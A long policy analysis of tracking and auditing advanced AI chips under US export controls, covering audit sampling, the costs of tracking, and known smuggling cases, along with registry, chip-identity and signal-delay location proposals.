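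False alerts nearly made the EU's medicines verification system useless at first. Five months after it started, 40 per cent of manufacturers had not connected and the false-alert rate was 3 per cent (Brennan, 2019, *40% of Manufacturers Fail to Connect to EU Medicines Verification System*). The main causes of the false alerts were missing or incorrect data from manufacturers and badly configured scanners. The organisation that runs the system proposed letting pharmacies dispense packs despite the alerts until the rate fell below 0.05 per cent. By December 2025 the alert rate was 0.08 per cent, which still means about 11 million alerts a year if it applies to every transaction. *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (European Commission, 2024) reports that the European Medicines Agency had only 11 confirmed cases of falsification among medicines authorised at EU level between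 2019 and mid-2024.

At the invented packager, a false-alert rate of 3 per cent would mean 720 false alarms for every 24,000 packages, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. At 0.08 per cent there would be about 19, which a small team could investigate. A tracking scheme for chips would therefore need a trial period to clean up its data before anybody relied on its alerts.

The United States instead has the companies that trade a medicine exchange electronic records as it changes hands. Each package carries a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, according to HSToday. Congress passed the law in 2013, and its strictest tracing duties took effect ten years later, though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then gave companies more time. Pharmacies whose owners employ no more than 25 pharmacists and technicians are exempt until 27 November 2027, according to FDA's *Exemptions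 under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. The change could go faster for AI chips because far fewer companies are involved, but the medicine industry had the advantage that one country's law covered all its companies.

### What it costs, and who pays

No one seems to have published a reliable figure for the cost of tracking each chip. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which like BIS is part of the Commerce Department, held a workshop on chip traceability in January 2026 with participants including Google, Microsoft, AMD, Intel and Micron. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that cost came up repeatedly, but the companies did not agree on who should bear it. One group of participants proposed a trial, about a year after the workshop, to measure the added cost. NIST plans to build a prototype and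 will probably present its progress in spring 2027.

A rough calculation suggests that tracking would add little to the cost of an AI processor. If it adds $10 to each package, which seems a high estimate for a plant that already has cameras and a database, the invented packager would pay $240,000 a month. That $10 is about 0.03 per cent of the price of a $30,000 processor. But the packager earns only a small part of that price, and on a cheap chip $10 could exceed the profit. This helps explain why OSATs were slow to adopt E142 and why a rule for all semiconductors would meet much stronger resistance than one for 3A090.a chips. European law avoided the argument over cost by making the drug companies pay for the shared database.

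Staff time may cost more than the database, since people still have to count stock, watch scrap being destroyed and follow up every discrepancy.

### Competitors under one roof

An OSAT often works for competing designers, and even simple totals can reveal their secrets. Suppose two designers share an OSAT. If the first knows that the plant shipped 22,500 packages for it and sees that the plant shipped 60,000 in total, it can work out that its rival took 37,500, perhaps weeks before the rival reports its sales. The scrap figures would reveal the rival's failure rate in the same way.

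The packager can avoid this by keeping a separate account for each customer and showing the full set only to the government or an auditor. This also suits ACM, which requires a foundry to account only for the goods it sent.

In October 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) raised further objections in its comments on NIST's draft framework for tracing goods through manufacturing. It argued that companies regard their suppliers' names as trade secrets, and that their customers may also be their competitors. A customer that learned which outside firms had designed a chip might hire away the engineers and build a replacement. Anyone able to search a central database in bulk could map a company's sales, suppliers and customers.

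The association proposed a voluntary system that stores only links. Each company would keep its own data and decide who may see it, and the system would limit who could query it and how many queries they could make. This would deal with most of the risk. In the European medicine system, a pharmacist can learn whether a pack's code is valid without seeing how many packs the manufacturer sold. A server maker could check a processor's serial number in the same way.

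The association also asked NIST to delete the proposed records for splitting, converting and modifying goods, because each manufacturer should handle those steps internally. Deleting them would cause difficulty for export controls. At a packager, those steps turn 48,000 dies into 24,000 packages, 960 of which become scrap. An outside system that recorded only arrivals and departures would show 50,000 dies going in and 22,500 packages coming out, with only the packager's word to explain the rest. The association did accept that companies need to link incoming materials to outgoing ones. A workable compromise might leave the detailed process records with the packager but require it to give the shipper the serial numbers of the scrapped packages.

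The association has won a similar argument before. The Commerce Department once proposed that makers of internet-connected vehicles submit a list of the hardware components in their products. After industry objected, the department accepted a declaration of conformity instead.

### Passing the records on

Companies share manufacturing data when they expect to gain from it, usually to find out why chips fail. They worry about theft of their designs and methods, so many use an outside platform that controls who sees what. Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing* gives examples from PDF Solutions, NI and Athinia, a joint venture of Merck and Palantir. Others still send files by email. An executive at PDF Solutions, which sells an alternative, said the sender then does not know whether the file arrived or whether the recipient can open it.

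Accounting for controlled chips would take much less data than these platforms already carry. Eli Roth of Teradyne told the magazine that companies guard their device test data most closely, followed by data about how they process wafers. The balance equation uses neither. For each item, it needs a serial number, the date, the sender and recipient, and whether the item was shipped, scrapped or still in stock. The scrap rate is sensitive, but a foundry or designer usually knows it already for its own products.

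Habit was part of the obstacle for the companies at the NIST workshop. Few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one, though they were willing to agree on common terms and ways to connect their existing systems. One group gave itself six months to agree on the smallest set of data that would allow automated audits. Lightman and colleagues list no independent packagers among the speakers and panellists, although these companies would have to record the step from die to package.

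## Who checks the records, and what can an audit show?

BIS's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* requires companies to keep accounts of their controlled chips but does not require anybody to audit them. An outsider might never read a packager's accounts, however accurate they are. Any check has to come from the company, its customer, a private auditor or the government.

| Check | Does ACM require it? | Main weakness |
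|---|---|---|
| Internal audit by the company's own staff | No, though BIS advises it | The auditors work for the company they are checking |
| A customer's audit of its supplier | No, it depends on their contract | The customer may need the supplier's production capacity too badly to press hard |
| Review by a private auditor | No | The audited company pays, and usually decides what the auditor looks at |
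| Government inspection | The company must produce its records if BIS asks | BIS has few inspectors, and needs a foreign government's consent to inspect a site abroad |

BIS publishes a sample audit checklist in its guidance on compliance programmes. Internal audits are voluntary unless BIS orders one, usually as part of a settlement with a company that has broken the rules. Approved chip designers and OSATs have agreed to on-site reviews by US officials as a condition of their status. Test houses, server factories and warehouses have not agreed to such reviews unless they are on one of the approved lists for another reason.

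Large companies already pay private auditors, who often attend stock counts, to check their financial accounts. These auditors look for errors big enough to mislead investors. Forty missing processors at $30,000 each would be worth $1.2 million, far too little to matter in Nvidia's accounts.

### What BIS can demand

Part 762 of the EAR requires companies that export under any licence exception to keep records of the transaction. BIS's *Period of retention* sets the period at five years from the latest of several events, including the export from the United States and any known reexport, transfer or diversion. If a foundry in Arizona ships dies to Malaysia in January 2027, it must keep the records until January 2032. If it learns that the packager sent the finished processors to Mexico in June 2028, the period runs until June 2033. Limiting the rule to known events has a slightly perverse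 result, because an exporter that never asks where its goods went may discard its records sooner.

Once an official has asked for a record, the company may not destroy it without permission, even after the five years are over.

BIS's *Producing and inspecting records* allows officials to ask anyone in the United States for the records the EAR require, and to inspect and copy them free of charge. BIS prefers voluntary cooperation, but if a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. Companies abroad must also produce the records the EAR require them to keep, but an American court has little power over a Malaysian warehouse operator with no assets in the United States. BIS can instead threaten to cut off the operator's supply of American goods.

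### Inspections abroad

BIS calls its visits to foreign companies end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, officials visit the proposed recipient before BIS decides on a licence application. In a post-shipment verification, they visit after the goods have shipped to see whether they arrived and how the recipient is using them. Companies using ACM do not apply for a licence, so in practice BIS can only carry out post-shipment verifications. To do that, it has to know about the shipment, and it may have no record of one that began outside the United States.

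American officials have no right to enter a factory in another country, so they need the host government's consent. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials attend. Arranging a visit takes time, which a dishonest company can use to prepare. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy for governments that delay. If a check has not taken place after 60 days, BIS begins adding the company to its Unverified List, and after another 60 days it begins moving the company to the Entity List.

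According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 18 Entities Added to Unverified List*, nobody may use a licence exception, including ACM, for a shipment involving a company on the Unverified List. Even for goods that need no licence, the exporter must first obtain a signed statement from the company. BIS can also punish obstruction directly. In September 2025 it put an Indian company, AR Sales, on the Entity List for diverting American goods to Russia, and added that the company's evasive behaviour had prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

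A check is useful only if somebody acts on the result. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, examined BIS's enforcement of its controls on Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023. It found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and that supervisors did not receive evidence collected by inspectors. BIS also did not always open an investigation when a check went badly.

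A month later, the watchdog published its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which looked at post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. Salehi (2026) reports in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* that BIS was not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. These audits covered all kinds of controlled goods, but the same inspectors would visit a chip warehouse.

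### Staff, money and penalties

BIS's enforcement unit is growing quickly from a small base. Except for two 2025 figures, the figures below come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the congressional testimony of the official who runs BIS. The two exceptions come from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) and *BIS head defends budget hike request* (Axios, 2025). The US government's fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2027 has already started.

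| Enforcement unit | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | Not given | 299 | 669 |
| Officers abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The number of officers abroad seems to have doubled in about a year, though the 2025 figure covers export control officers and the later figures cover "enforcement officials", which may be a wider group. Kessler told Congress that the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and ought to be "orders of magnitude larger". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the numbers support him. BIS reported roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide for fiscal 2023, covering everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. The whole agency, including its rule-writing and licensing staff, had a budget of $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant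 Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

More money alone may not be enough. In June 2025 GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and planned its staffing one budget at a time. Kessler's request does include 38 engineers and technical experts to support enforcement. Chip cases need them because an investigator has to know whether a product meets the control thresholds before calling its shipment illegal.

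The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For AI processors at $30,000 each, twice the value is the higher figure for any shipment of more than six. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the civil penalties were too low to deter. A simple calculation shows when he is right. Suppose a company expects a profit equal to half the value of the goods from an illegal sale. A fine of twice the value outweighs that profit only if the chance of having to pay it is above 25 per cent:

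expected fine = chance of paying × 2 × value

expected fine > 0.5 × value, if chance of paying > 0.25

With so few inspectors, a careful smuggler's chance of being caught is probably well below that. Established companies risk more than the fine, because BIS can bar them from handling American goods altogether.

BIS has also become more severe, with total monetary penalties rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. A few large settlements can dominate such totals, so they are a poor measure of how many violations BIS detects. Smaller cases can be more relevant to tracking. In one that Peters described, Exyte Management had to pay $1.5 million for not stopping goods from passing to companies on the Entity List within the same country.

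### An audit, step by step

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes separate methods for verifying where a chip is, who has it and what it is doing. An audit of factory and warehouse records mainly helps verify where a chip is, and partly who has it. It cannot show what a chip computes after delivery.

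Suppose a test house in Taiwan has recorded 12,000 processors sent to a warehouse in Singapore over six months. The warehouse started with none and has recorded 11,800 arrivals, 1,750 deliveries to customers and 50 damaged processors sent for destruction, so an auditor should find 10,000 in stock.

1. **Compare the two companies' ledgers.** The auditor gets each ledger directly from the company that keeps it. The difference here is 200. An air waybill shows that a consignment of 200 left Taiwan on the last day of the period, and the warehouse recorded its arrival two days later. If there were no such consignment, the auditor would have found a loss before visiting either building.
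2. **Test serial numbers against shipping records.** The auditor picks numbers from the test house's dispatch list and looks for them in the warehouse, which can reveal missing processors. Then the auditor picks processors from the shelves and looks for their numbers on the dispatch list. A processor that isn't on the list came from somewhere else, and may be there to replace one that has gone.
3. **Count the stock.** The warehouse stops all movements during the count, so that nobody can carry a box from the uncounted side to the counted side or the other way. If the company has several warehouses, the auditor's team counts them on the same day, because otherwise the same processors could appear in two counts.
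4. **Check the scrap certificates.** The auditor asks the recycling company for its own record of the 50 damaged processors. The warehouse's copy of the certificate could be a forgery. A good certificate lists serial numbers and names somebody who watched the destruction, while one that records only "electronic waste, 60 kg" proves almost nothing.
5. **Trace the customers.** For the 1,750 deliveries, the auditor finds out who bought the processors, who owns the buyers and which licence or other exception covered each sale, since ACM does not.

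Comparing the ledgers before counting the processors saves work, because the comparison takes little effort and shows the auditor where to look, while opening sealed boxes is slow and may damage valuable goods. If the missing consignment had never been entered in the warehouse's books, an auditor who started with the count would find exactly the 10,000 processors recorded there and miss the discrepancy.

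### How many chips to check

Nobody needs to inspect all 10,000 processors to discover a large problem. If 5 per cent of a large stock is missing or fake, each random check has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 59 checks all find nothing is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

so the chance of finding at least one bad case is about 95 per cent. The general formula for a sample of *n*, when a share *p* of the stock is bad, is

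chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A handy approximation is that a 95 per cent chance takes about 3 ÷ *p* checks. Small losses therefore need much larger samples.

| Share missing or fake | Chance that 59 checks find a case | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 95 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 45 per cent | 299 |
| 0.4 per cent | 21 per cent | 748 |
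| 0.1 per cent | 6 per cent | 2,995 |

These figures apply to a very large stock. A smaller one needs somewhat fewer checks, because the auditor never draws the same processor twice. In the Singapore warehouse, a loss of 0.4 per cent is 40 processors, enough for five AI servers. An auditor who checked 59 processors would probably miss this loss.

After 59 checks without a bad case, the auditor can be reasonably confident only that less than 5 per cent of the stock is bad. Almost 500 processors could still be missing. If they were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 7.9 million, or two-thirds of the amount at which BIS now requires a licence for a data centre serving Chinese companies.

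The arithmetic holds only if the inspection detects every bad case in the sample. Suppose 5 per cent of the processors are fakes, but a scan of the package code exposes only one fake in five because the rest carry copied codes. Each check then has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a fake, and the auditor needs 299 checks instead of 59. If every fake has a convincing code, scanning all 10,000 processors will find none of the fakes. Using a tester to read the internal identifiers of 59 processors would be far more useful.

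The sample must also come from the right list and be random. An auditor looking for missing processors has to draw serial numbers from the ledger, because a missing processor cannot appear in a sample taken from the shelves. If warehouse staff choose which boxes to open, they can avoid the bad ones. Taking all 59 processors from one crate is nearly as bad. Thefts and fakes tend to be concentrated in particular consignments, so the 59 checks are not independent and amount to a check of one crate.

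### Who owns the customer

Finding out who owns the companies that buy processors is harder than counting the processors. ACM's headquarters test and the November 2026 rule both depend on knowing who the owners are. LexBlog explains that BIS's 2026 guidance means exporters need to trace a customer's ultimate owners wherever the customer operates.

Company registers often name only the immediate shareholder. That shareholder may be a company in the British Virgin Islands, where the public cannot look up the owners, or a person who holds the shares for someone else. Singapore requires companies to identify the people who control them but does not open that register to the public. A foundry in Taiwan must therefore rely largely on what the customer tells it. Control can also come from a loan or a supply contract, which share registers do not record, and ownership can change the day after the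 check.

An auditor can ask for the full chain of owners, compare each link with the local company register, and check whether the directors, the bank account and the source of payment match what the company has said. If the auditor finds no Chinese parent, that doesn't prove that none exists.

The rules also differ on how much ownership matters. In September 2025 BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions on Entity List companies to other companies that they own. The rule applies when one or more listed parties own at least 50 per cent of a company, directly or indirectly, according to Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*. It covers the separate list of military end users in the same way. Before that, a legally separate subsidiary was generally free of the restrictions unless BIS had listed it by name.

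The White House announced a one-year suspension of the rule on 1 November 2025, after President Trump met President Xi of China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through 10 January 2027, without giving a reason for the short extension. Unless BIS acts again, exporters will have to apply the 50 per cent test after that date.

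In a hypothetical case, two Chinese companies on the Entity List own 30 and 25 per cent of a server manufacturer in Singapore, and a Singaporean family owns the rest.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Headquarters test in ACM | The manufacturer probably passes, because it has its headquarters in Singapore and neither Chinese company is its parent |
| Affiliates rule, if in force | The manufacturer is restricted, because listed companies own 55 per cent of it |

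While the suspension lasts, a packager could apparently send this manufacturer processors under ACM, though the Chinese stakes should prompt the packager to ask more questions. The affiliates rule would also make the auditor's task harder. The auditor would have to identify every substantial shareholder, check each against the lists and add up the percentages held, whereas the headquarters test requires finding only the company at the top of the chain.

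### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

A company's records can be accurate even when its shipments are illegal. Applied Materials, an American manufacturer of chipmaking equipment, sold SMIC, China's largest foundry, ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials had built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to China.

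On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials in a letter that the company needed a licence to send this equipment to SMIC. In December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied Materials applied for licences, but it also sped up a plan for what it called a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester partly built the modules for each SMIC order and packed nearly all the remaining parts. A subsidiary in South Korea finished the assembly and testing and sent the equipment to SMIC, but the subsidiary stored some modules without doing any work on them. The day after BIS's letter, a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

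The company's trade specialists believed that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment and made it foreign. That idea comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block by hand when a shipment met the criteria on an internal checklist.

BIS found 54 illegal shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and two further attempts, worth $126,250,150 in total. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed in February 2026 to pay $252,500,300, twice that amount. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) called the penalty the legal maximum and the second-highest in the agency's history. The employees and executives responsible had left the company by then.

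The settlement also requires the company to conduct two internal audits of its shipments of chipmaking equipment to and within China, covering 2026 and 2027, although BIS accepted that the violations arose from a misunderstanding of the law. The audits must examine the company's record-keeping, and BIS will receive the results. A three-year ban on handling American exports is suspended as long as the company pays and completes the audits on time.

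Counting the equipment would not have caught these violations. It left Massachusetts, arrived in Korea, left again and reached the customer named in the order, so every ledger could have balanced. An internal auditor could have found the problem by listing every manual override and asking an outside lawyer to review the reason for each. The routing was another clue, because the company still shipped to its other customers directly from Gloucester.

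Such mistakes may become more common if companies get less help with the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that the government's training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen.

### Can a company's own records be trusted?

The obvious objection to ACM is that the company keeping the ledger has a reason to lie. A manager who diverts 400 processors can enter false deliveries for all of them in an afternoon. The company does not have to send the ledger to anyone, and BIS, with 299 enforcement positions, will rarely ask for it.

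Defenders of self-kept records can reply that the false entries create new risks for the manager. Failing to keep the required records is itself a violation, and so is giving BIS false ones. The entries also have to match the files kept by the sender, the carrier, the customer and the recycling company, and some of their employees may talk to investigators. Investigators can then use the dates, names and serial numbers to prove that the diversion was deliberate.

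BIS built much of its case on Applied Materials' internal documents, which included the reasons for the Korean route and showed how staff released blocked shipments. But the company thought it was acting lawfully, so it had little reason to hide its actions. People who know they are breaking the law write less down. A shell company can also dissolve long before its five-year record-keeping period ends, and fining a dissolved company has little effect.

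Self-kept records are therefore much better evidence against an established manufacturer than against a front company, and more useful for following up a tip-off than for discovering diversion. BIS could improve on this without a new rule, because it can already ask both the sender and the recipient of a shipment for their ledgers. Comparing a few randomly chosen pairs of ledgers each quarter would take little staff time, and companies would then know that BIS might catch a false entry by checking it against the other party's records.

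## Would tracking have stopped the known cases of diversion?

License Exception ACM requires records only up to the last factory or warehouse before the sale. Most of the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered began after a supplier had delivered the chips to a customer who appeared lawful.

### How many chips have reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The best-known early estimate, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). At the median, these chips supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent across the estimates.

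*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power), about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. The first started with the public allegations of smuggling from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate started with the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales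 of each, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who avoid the market, which gave a median of 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

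The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

The detection rate is the weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate of total diversion. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all diversion, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If they have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 1 million at 10 per cent and 125,000 at 80 per cent. Two cases, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90 per cent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of known cases, and neither rests on a conviction.

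Trade figures provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 processors at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's Super Micro figures. Some of the gap could come from differences in how customs authorities record trade. They often record imports by country of origin and exports by first destination, so a Malaysian server that travels through Hong Kong can appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China.

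The research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutions that probably acquired restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

### Super Micro

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's processors. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and two other people with conspiring to violate export control law, smuggling, and conspiring to defraud the United States. The indictment did not charge the company. A House committee took up a chip-tracking bill a week later, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the case gave the bill new urgency.

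Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a firm in Southeast Asia that the indictment calls Company-1. According to the indictment, Company-1 could not store or use so many servers, and most of them went on to China through brokers. The indictment gives a value for only some of these shipments, $510 million of servers in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

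According to press reports, the indictment also alleges that the defendants filled a warehouse with non-working copies of the servers for inspectors to see, and that people working with the defendants moved serial-number labels from the real servers to the copies. If so, an inspector who counted the boxes and scanned the labels would have found nothing missing.

Super Micro's dispatch records could have been accurate, because the servers did go to the customer on the order. The missing record was a list of the processors running at Company-1's sites, which ACM does not require and which somebody would have had to obtain from the machines themselves.

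### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, runs data centres and rents out their computing power. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's servers at several sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, at a site Nvidia did not visit, or in the hands of a lawful buyer.

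Mills (2026), in *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims*, reported that inspectors found sealed Nvidia equipment at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre. Mills took this as a sign that the equipment was meant to be shipped elsewhere, but it could equally have been waiting for installation.

The US government has confirmed less than this. In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible diversion, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records, according to the official statement in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June 2025 BIS agents checked a site in Singapore with local police, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Its statement did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

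Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports to China. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's future uncertain as Megaspeed pledges to cooperate* (2026) reports that the company promised in November 2026 to cooperate with the US investigation. Singapore is also investigating. None of these official statements establishes that Megaspeed's processors reached China.

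Mills also reported that a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed acquired $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. If those dates are right, equipment was still arriving eight months after Nvidia's own ban, perhaps from other companies that build servers with Nvidia's processors. One seller's blacklist does little if other sellers do not share it, and Epoch AI mentions reports that Megaspeed also bought from the server maker Aivres.

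In this case, the useful comparison was made, between the processors Megaspeed had imported and those at its sites. Nvidia made its count although no manufacturing rule required it to.

### Hao Global and the Singapore fraud case

The strongest evidence comes from a much smaller case. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 processors and had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China.

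Selling a processor to a company in Texas is not an export, so ACM and its counting requirement did not apply. The law required truthful export declarations, but the smugglers wrote those themselves.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use their servers. Epoch AI's list links about 15,600 H100s, worth $390 million, to the case. A Singaporean minister said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. A signed confirmation from the real user would have helped, like the one that License Exception HBM requires from a packager.

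### Where the chips were lost

The table adds the case of TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei, in which the loss happened at the foundry stage.

| Case | Where the chips left lawful channels | Record that would have shown it | Did a manufacturing rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (alleged) | After the server maker delivered to a customer in Southeast Asia | Electronic identities of the processors running at the customer's sites | No |
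| Megaspeed (under investigation) | If anywhere, after delivery to the data-centre operator | The operator's stock compared with its imports, by serial number | No |
| Hao Global (guilty plea) | After a sale inside the United States | The buyer's onward sales, and truthful export declarations | No, though general export law required the declarations |
| Singapore fraud case (alleged) | After suppliers delivered to a buyer that misstated the user | Confirmation from the real user | No |
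| TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei | When the foundry shipped dies to its customer | The customer's ownership and the final recipient of the dies | Not then. The foundry due diligence rule now requires more checks |

In the first four cases, the diversion could have happened even if every factory had accounted for every chip. Better counting inside factories would only have given investigators a reliable list of serial numbers to look for.

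Most of the cases therefore involve losses after manufacture, but these may not account for most of the computing power. The dies Huawei obtained from TSMC would be enough for about a million processors, each roughly four-fifths as fast as an H100 by common estimates. If Huawei packaged them all, that one failure at a foundry gave China more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Relaxing the checks on foundry customers would be a mistake, even though most smugglers operate further down the supply chain.

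### A registry of chips and owners

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. A central registry could track them beyond that point. The chip's designer would enter each chip's serial number, first buyer and intended site. Every later owner would have to register a sale, a move or the destruction of the chip, and a buyer could check that the seller was the registered owner.

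*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if it changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Otherwise each seller knows only its own customer, and after two or three resales there may be no one responsible for the chip.

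A registry might have raised an alarm about Company-1 before anyone visited it. Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro allegations involve about 80,000 processors, which would fill 10,000 servers of eight processors each. Servers of this kind draw between 10 and 14 kilowatts, so

power needed = 10,000 × 10 to 14 kilowatts = 100 to 140 megawatts

A data centre with 80,000 processors needs a substantial grid connection. An official who saw that many processors registered to a company without such a connection would have had good reason to ask where they were.

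But a smuggler has no reason to update the registry. A processor smuggled to Shenzhen would still be listed at an address in Malaysia, so someone has to check whether the entries are true.

### Proof of a chip's identity

The dummy servers show that labels are poor proof. A better test uses a secret key, a long number that never leaves the processor. The factory records a matching public key in the registry. To check a processor, a verifier sends it a new random number, which the processor signs with its secret key. The verifier then uses the public key to confirm that only this processor could have produced the signature. An earlier signature can't be reused because the random number changes each time.

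A dummy server could not pass this test. It contains no working processor, and a copied label does not include the key.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a processor may be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then use a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer on behalf of a processor in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each processor by small differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, their prototype re-identified processors with up to 100 per cent accuracy. The method would have to work across hundreds of thousands of processors, of different ages and at different temperatures, before a regulator could depend on it.

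### Location from signal delay

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating a processor because the signals barely penetrate a data centre and are fairly easy to fake. Most proposals rely on signal delay instead. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the processor a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, as the LessWrong post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* notes. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond allows at most 100 kilometres between the landmark and the processor:

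greatest possible distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 kilometres

If a processor at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, responds to a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 300 kilometres from Singapore. A response from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, would take at least 20 milliseconds because Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away.

A smuggler can delay a processor's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the processor can appear further away than it is but never nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore argues that response time is harder to falsify than satellite positioning, and that the rough position it gives is precise enough for export controls.

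Real networks are slower than the theoretical limit, because cables take detours and equipment needs time to forward the signal. The LessWrong post's example assumes about six times the minimum delay. A processor would then have to be within 100 kilometres of a landmark to answer in 6 milliseconds, although an answer in that time would only prove that it was within 600 kilometres. A slow answer is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, because it could come from a processor in China or from one in a lawful data centre with a bad connection.

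Location checks are also harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply in under about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a site across the border. Many legitimate data centres nearby would fail that test.

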